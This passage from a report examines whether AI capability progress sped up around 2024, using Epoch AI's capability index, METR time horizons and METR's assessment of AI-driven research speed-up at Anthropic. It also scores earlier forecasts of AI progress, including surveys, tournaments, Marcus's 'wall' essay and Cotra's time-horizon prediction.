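| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 23.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 15 | 21.2 | 17 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5 | 12.4 | 28 |

All five speeds come from four models by one developer. Someone could pick the first row to argue that progress had nearly stopped, or the last to argue that it was explosive.

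GPT-4.5 is a particularly poor endpoint for measuring the frontier. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7, five points more than GPT-4.5. Ending the period with o1 instead raises the measured rate of progress since GPT-4 from 6 to 9 points a year.

The measured pace also depends on release dates, which depend on business decisions as well as on when a model was ready. If OpenAI had held back the same GPT-5 for another three months, the measured pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have been 14 points a year instead of 17.

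Progress averaged 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 17 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but these rates don't show that the pace nearly tripled. The two periods overlap by more than nine months, and both include the 8.8-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

Comparing GPT-4 to GPT-4o with GPT-4o to GPT-5 removes the overlap, but both periods still use GPT-4o's score, which has a 90% interval of 124.2 to 130.7. The speeds are 3.8 and 15.7 points a year if the true score is at the top of that interval, and −1.7 and 20.9 if it is at the bottom. An error in the shared score raises one speed and lowers the other, and both changes add to the error in the apparent acceleration. Even at the top of the interval, where the difference is smallest, the later period is more than four times as fast, so this one score is unlikely to explain the difference.

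### Fitting a line with a bend

A more careful test uses all the records and compares a straight line with one that bends:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted this formula to the 17 models that held the record between December 2021 and November 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope rose from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 after it.

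A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers needed a penalty for the extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is one such penalty:

AIC = n ln(S / n) + 2k,

where S is the sum of squared errors, k is the number of parameters and lower is better. The straight line has two parameters and an S of about 237, which gives an AIC of 48.8. The bent line has four parameters and an S of about 138, which gives 43.6. The difference of 5.2 means that the bent line has e^(5.2/2), or 13.5, times as much support.

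That ratio probably overstates the evidence. The usual correction for small samples lowers it to about 4. The formula also counts τ as one ordinary parameter, although choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives the line more freedom to fit random scatter than an ordinary parameter would. When Epoch AI resampled the models at random and refitted both lines, the bent line had the better AIC 90% of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times.

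The earlier slope is less reliable than the later one. Only six of the 17 records come from before the breakpoint, and four of those fall between December 2021 and March 2022, when the record rose from Gopher's 104.0 to GPT-3.5's 118.6. The record grew by 10 points a year if the first period runs from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but by 4 if it starts with GPT-3.5 instead. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions.

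### Predicting later models

A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. In its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted the performance of AI models left out of the fit. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks.

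The researchers compared eight curves on each measure. One was a straight line, another was a straight line with at most one bend, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved smoothly upwards, ranging from growth slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. They then added one model to the fit, predicted again, and repeated this until no models were left to add. Their main score was the average error over the following six months, a horizon they had chosen in advance. They also repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data. One of these fills in the days between releases, so that several releases close together don't look like faster progress.

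A straight line predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly less well than accelerating curves did. Across the three measures combined, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

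WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its results best. This is perhaps because developers have not trained their models much for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

Testing a curve's predictions on later data guards well against fitting random scatter, but less well against hindsight. In April 2026 the researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well, and this helped them decide which models to put on separate lines.

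### When the speed changed in 2024

Epoch AI updated the two-line analysis with ECI data up to September 2026. The table compares it with the earlier single breakpoint.

| | Line with one bend | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Records used | 17, December 2021 to November 2025 | 23, March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower speed | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster speed | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
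| Start of faster growth | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Sudden jump | none allowed | about 4.7 points |

The speeds are similar, but the dates differ. The 90% interval for the bent line's single breakpoint runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. Taken at face value, this would rule out reasoning models as the cause.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from fitting a bent line, which can't jump because its two pieces have to meet. If scores jumped in late 2024, the best-fitting bent line would start rising more steeply some months earlier. When the two lines are fitted separately, the jump in September 2024 equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

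But models that don't write out their reasoning also began improving faster in 2024. The best of them gained only 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then about 11 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A single trend line with a slope of 6 points a year doesn't show this change. Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things within a few months, including using more reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer. Some of these changes may have improved these models too.

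There is good evidence that progress on checkable coding and mathematics tasks sped up in 2024, since the speed-up appears on several measures and when different curves are fitted to the data. The evidence that it began in a particular month, or that reasoning was the only cause, is much weaker.

### False alarms and shared errors

Tests for acceleration can detect one that never happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested acceleration detection on synthetic data, for which the researchers knew the true speed, and found that false alarms were a problem. Repeated testing makes them more likely. If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm were run every month and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. In practice each month's data overlaps with the last, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. A stricter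 threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this happening to the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A capability record can accelerate in a similar way when a faster-improving developer overtakes the previous leader.

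Agreement between measures is good evidence only if their errors are independent. The ECI and METR's time horizon share many models and both favour checkable tasks, so heavier training on such tasks would make both accelerate even if models improved no faster at other work. The mathematics index adds less evidence than it seems to, because much of its data, like the ECI's, comes from Epoch AI's own benchmark results. WeirdML would be the most useful independent check, but it shows no acceleration and has too little early data to settle whether there was one.

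### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount figures and staff surveys. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

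METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's staff disagreed about the estimate, but most of those who worked on the project accepted it. One reason for caution is that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, as METR explains in the text translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

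The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include all the uncertainty about method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

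A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public ECI scores gives a similar range. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later with a slightly lower score, the factor is 1.4. After October 2025, the best score across all developers rose only about 1.2 times as fast as before. These comparisons use uncertain scores from single models, so they can't show which factor is right, but all three factors suggest faster progress.

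METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three whose training ended between July and October 2026. Models at the end of a series have the greatest influence on its slope, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that they are decisive here. With public models alone, one could still claim a single jump with the model Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

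### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes most of the acceleration, with a best guess of about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the speed doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this judgement partly by elimination. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It also found interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working on its own. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the growth since October 2025 doesn't measure AI's effect alone.

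Staff surveys are weak evidence for a particular speedup. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because AI can't speed up some of the work. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes about half as long.

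People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial isn't evidence that AI slows down Anthropic's staff, but it is a good reason to distrust their estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

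The stronger evidence for AI's role may be in what Anthropic redacted. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

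Redactions can affect even a report's main figure. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic considered a speed-up of more than two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

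METR also says its own estimate may be too high, because AECI measures mostly checkable tasks and because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months or if AECI misses practical gains. Outsiders have good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and a factor between 1.4 and 2 is plausible, but the share of the speedup that came from AI remains an informed guess.

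### What five years of records can settle

A five-year record such as the one from 2017 to 2022 can easily establish that performance rose, and often how fast it rose on average. Showing that the rise was a trend and not a one-off step takes more evidence. Suppose a measure stands at 0 for two years, jumps to 8 and stays there for the remaining four. A straight line fitted to the six yearly values has a slope of 1.8 a year and a standard error of 0.6, so the slope is significant at the usual 5% level even though the data contain a single jump and no trend.

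A better test is to remove the largest gain and see whether the remaining data still show improvement. They do for image recognition, where the error rate fell by about 14% a year both before and after 2017. They also do for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its largest gain between successive records was 16 points, from GPT-3 to Gopher, but scores rose another 15 points in the year after Gopher. Both results are evidence against a single step in 2017, although they don't show whether new ideas or more compute kept performance rising.

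Five years of data can reveal a change of speed only if the change is large. With 27 evenly spaced releases and a scatter of 3 points, the slopes of the two halves have to differ by about 3 points a year for the change to be detectable. Correlated errors raise that to about 5. Training compute for the largest models passes this kind of test. Its doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months around the end of 2017, and the uncertainty intervals for the two periods don't overlap, although the AlphaGo systems at the end of the first period exaggerate the contrast.

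The combined capability measures can't be tested this way for those years. METR's series has only three models from the period, and a line with one bend has four parameters, so it would fit any three points perfectly. The ECI goes back only to December 2021, even in the version Epoch AI extended for its breakpoint analysis, because earlier models had too few results. Gopher's score in that version has an uncertainty range of 82 to 110, more than half as wide as the index's rise over the following four years.

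Even a complete five-year record would rarely be enough to tell a sudden change of speed from a gradual one. Suppose growth jumps from 8 to 15 points a year halfway through, so that the trend is a line with one bend. The closest parabola, which speeds up gradually, stays within 1.6 points of the bent line for all five years, and that is about half the scatter of a single model. It would take about 90 independent records to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. But two years after the data end, the parabola would be 12 points above the bent line, almost a full year of progress at the faster speed.

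## How earlier judgements of pace turned out

A forecast that gives a number and a date is a harder test of a judgement about pace than a good fit to past data. Hindsight can influence any fit to past data, but forecasters can't rely on it because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

### How to score a forecast

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

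(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, forecasters give a probability distribution. If they judge their own uncertainty well, about 90% of results fall inside their 90% intervals and about half fall above their medians. When most results fall above the medians, the forecasters have underestimated the pace.

### Forecasts from 2021 for four benchmarks

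In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics problems), Something Something v2 (video recognition) and adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to mislead the classifier).

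| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no, above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

Well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of four independent 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. The two misses, on MATH and MMLU, weren't independent, since better language models raise both scores, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be. Progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety properties were improving more slowly than capabilities. However, the result was still inside the forecast interval, and a single result like that is weak evidence of such a gap.

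The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on mathematical text, which its developers published on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Over a longer period, the forecasters clearly underestimated progress. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and MATH scores almost reached that level three years early.

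Small prizes, averaging about $20 per question, could explain part of the error, as could Hypermind's limit on how wide a distribution could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and that forecast had no such limit. The score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

Forecasts for the following year were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions he had registered in July 2022. The MATH record of June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two methods available at the time would give 74.2%.

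### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI.

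| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a language benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could produce all four. The experts still did clearly better on AI, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons.

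Steinhardt's review suggests that some superforecasters hadn't followed recent results. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%.

The groups weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and experts expected 60 times as much.

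### Median dates for broad milestones

In four large surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the first three surveys. The fourth took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

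| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

From 2016 to 2022, advances that look dramatic in hindsight did little to change researchers' long-range expectations. The first date moved by only one year, although those years brought the transformer, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. It then moved by 13 years in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. A smaller survey in 2019 gave a date of 2060, close to those from the first two rounds. Its researchers also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the change was not statistically significant.

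The 13-year shift is also hard to reconcile with the same people's answers about specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The wording of the question also affects the answers a great deal. In 2023, people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference can't explain the shift, because AI Impacts combined both versions in each round, and even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Grace's *FAQ* on the surveys also says that the questions stayed almost identical over time.

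None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The three revisions all went in the same direction, which is mild evidence that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters who use all available evidence should be as likely to revise their dates later as earlier, so three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel's estimates of when most of its members would agree that AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are later than 2042, but the questions are worded too differently to conclude that forecasts have moved later.

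### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

The best-known claim that progress was about to slow comes from *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022. The text was more cautious than the title. Marcus suggested that deep learning might be "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that trustworthy AI would need hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He gave no date or score against which to test the claim, so it can't be given a Brier score.

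That judgement of pace was wrong. Sixteen weeks later, Minerva raised the record on MATH, a test of reasoning, from 7% to 50.3%. GPT-4 then set the MMLU record of June 2023, and Steinhardt attributes most of that gain to scaling up. Progress on combined capability measures sped up further in 2024.

Marcus has answered several times. In *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024), he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" and said he would slightly soften the title of his earlier essay. He stood by its argument, which he said was about why scaling would not be enough for general intelligence. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (Marcus, 2025), he wrote that the essay had come too soon. He counted one more huge advance across the board since then, GPT-4. He saw the new reasoning models as support for his view, because developers had needed a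 new technique and the gains were mainly in areas such as coding and mathematics.

The title of Marcus's most recent answer, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, refers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Marcus credits the tool's success to the conventional code around the language model rather than to scaling.

The claim that scaling alone is not enough has held up better than the claim about diminishing returns, since developers did add reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools. But it is also much harder to refute. Every AI product runs inside ordinary program code, so if that is enough to make a system a hybrid, almost any success would confirm the prediction. Marcus's position in an earlier exchange was hard to refute for a similar reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models had quickly fixed most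 of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus had accepted that correct answers were becoming more likely, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Scores can settle whether correct answers have become more likely, but not whether that problem remains.

### Radiologists and the five-year forecast

Marcus opened his essay with a forecast that had instead overestimated progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

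The five years ended in 2021. In March 2022, Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist, and he repeated this in 2024. Hinton had combined a forecast about reading images with advice about a profession. The lack of replacements is strong evidence against the advice but weaker evidence about the forecast, in which he named no type of scan and no standard of comparison. According to Marcus, one reason reading images differs from doing a radiologist's job is that AI systems worked mostly from images and made little use of the patient's history. Hinton was still confident about deep learning in general near the end of the five years, telling *MIT Technology Review* in November 2020 that it would "be able to do everything".

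Some forecasts look too fast for a while and then look plausible again. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities in that year. Its authors later postponed their own dates, and by August 2026 even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027. It concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion depends on METR's estimate of AI's share in the speed-up, which is an informed guess, so the scenario has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

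### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and she explained in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) why her forecast now seemed much too low.

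| Date | Forecast or measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, measured | about 5 hours |
| January 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15–40) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, measured | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5–66) |
| February 2026 | Cotra's revised guess for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, measured on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

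So far her first forecast has been more accurate than her revision. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is still within her original range.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cotra's revision, because METR changed the tasks. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 70 hours by November. Either the February figure was too high or the new tasks produce lower horizons. Cotra had good reasons to revise, since Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She also warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy and that METR might be unable to measure horizons as long as she now expected, but she still made a large change after one uncertain result.

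Other forecasters made the opposite error that spring. On 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began predicting what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

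### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasts from before 2021 show no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate the pace of AI progress. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 AI Impacts survey on its narrow milestones and judged that the surveyed researchers had expected nine to happen by the time of scoring, while ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive sooner by the same factor (0.29). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

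The errors of 2021 and 2022 were strongly biased in the opposite direction, at least for language models, but by 2025 the bias was much smaller. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

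| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the group's benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too slow and one was too fast. Its other forecasts were less accurate. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

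These people expected unusually fast progress, so their accuracy doesn't mean that experts in general had stopped underestimating it. A broader panel still underestimated it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, though later versions may be harder.

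### Extrapolation against judgement

In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results cover every subject in the tournament, and many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules, so the results don't establish that extrapolation was better for AI.

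Evidence from AI forecasts alone is more limited but points in a similar direction. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they reasoned about how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating its trend. Cotra's January forecast was also mostly an extrapolation.

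Extrapolation fails when the trend is very short or its cause changes. MATH was a new benchmark with few results, and the record of 7% gave no sign that scores would reach 50% within a year. Many people forecasting AI revenue for 2025 assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Extending OpenAI's 2018 compute trend would have missed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of thousands. The recent trend is a good starting point for forecasting an established measure over the next year or so, and a forecaster needs a specific reason to move far from it.

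### Memorable forecasts and early scoring

The essay about a wall and the advice about radiologists are famous largely because they were confident and turned out badly. Two cases can't show how often forecasters err, or in which direction. Surveys and tournaments are better evidence because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, but people can still choose afterwards which questions to count. Metaculus objected to an analysis that gave its community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, only slightly better than always answering 50%, because the analysis used a small subset of the questions. In its own review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. The choice of forecasters matters too. Steinhardt suspects that experts who register their predictions are more accurate than those who only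 talk about them.

Early scoring also makes forecasters look too cautious. If a group predicts a milestone for 2030 and it arrives in 2026, the error is clear within months, whereas a forecast that is too fast can't be shown wrong until its date has passed. The Olympiad question and the programming forecast for 2030 both have this bias. The tournament's questions about MATH and MMLU don't, because they were about scores in a fixed year, 2024. Forecasters still underestimated both. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.
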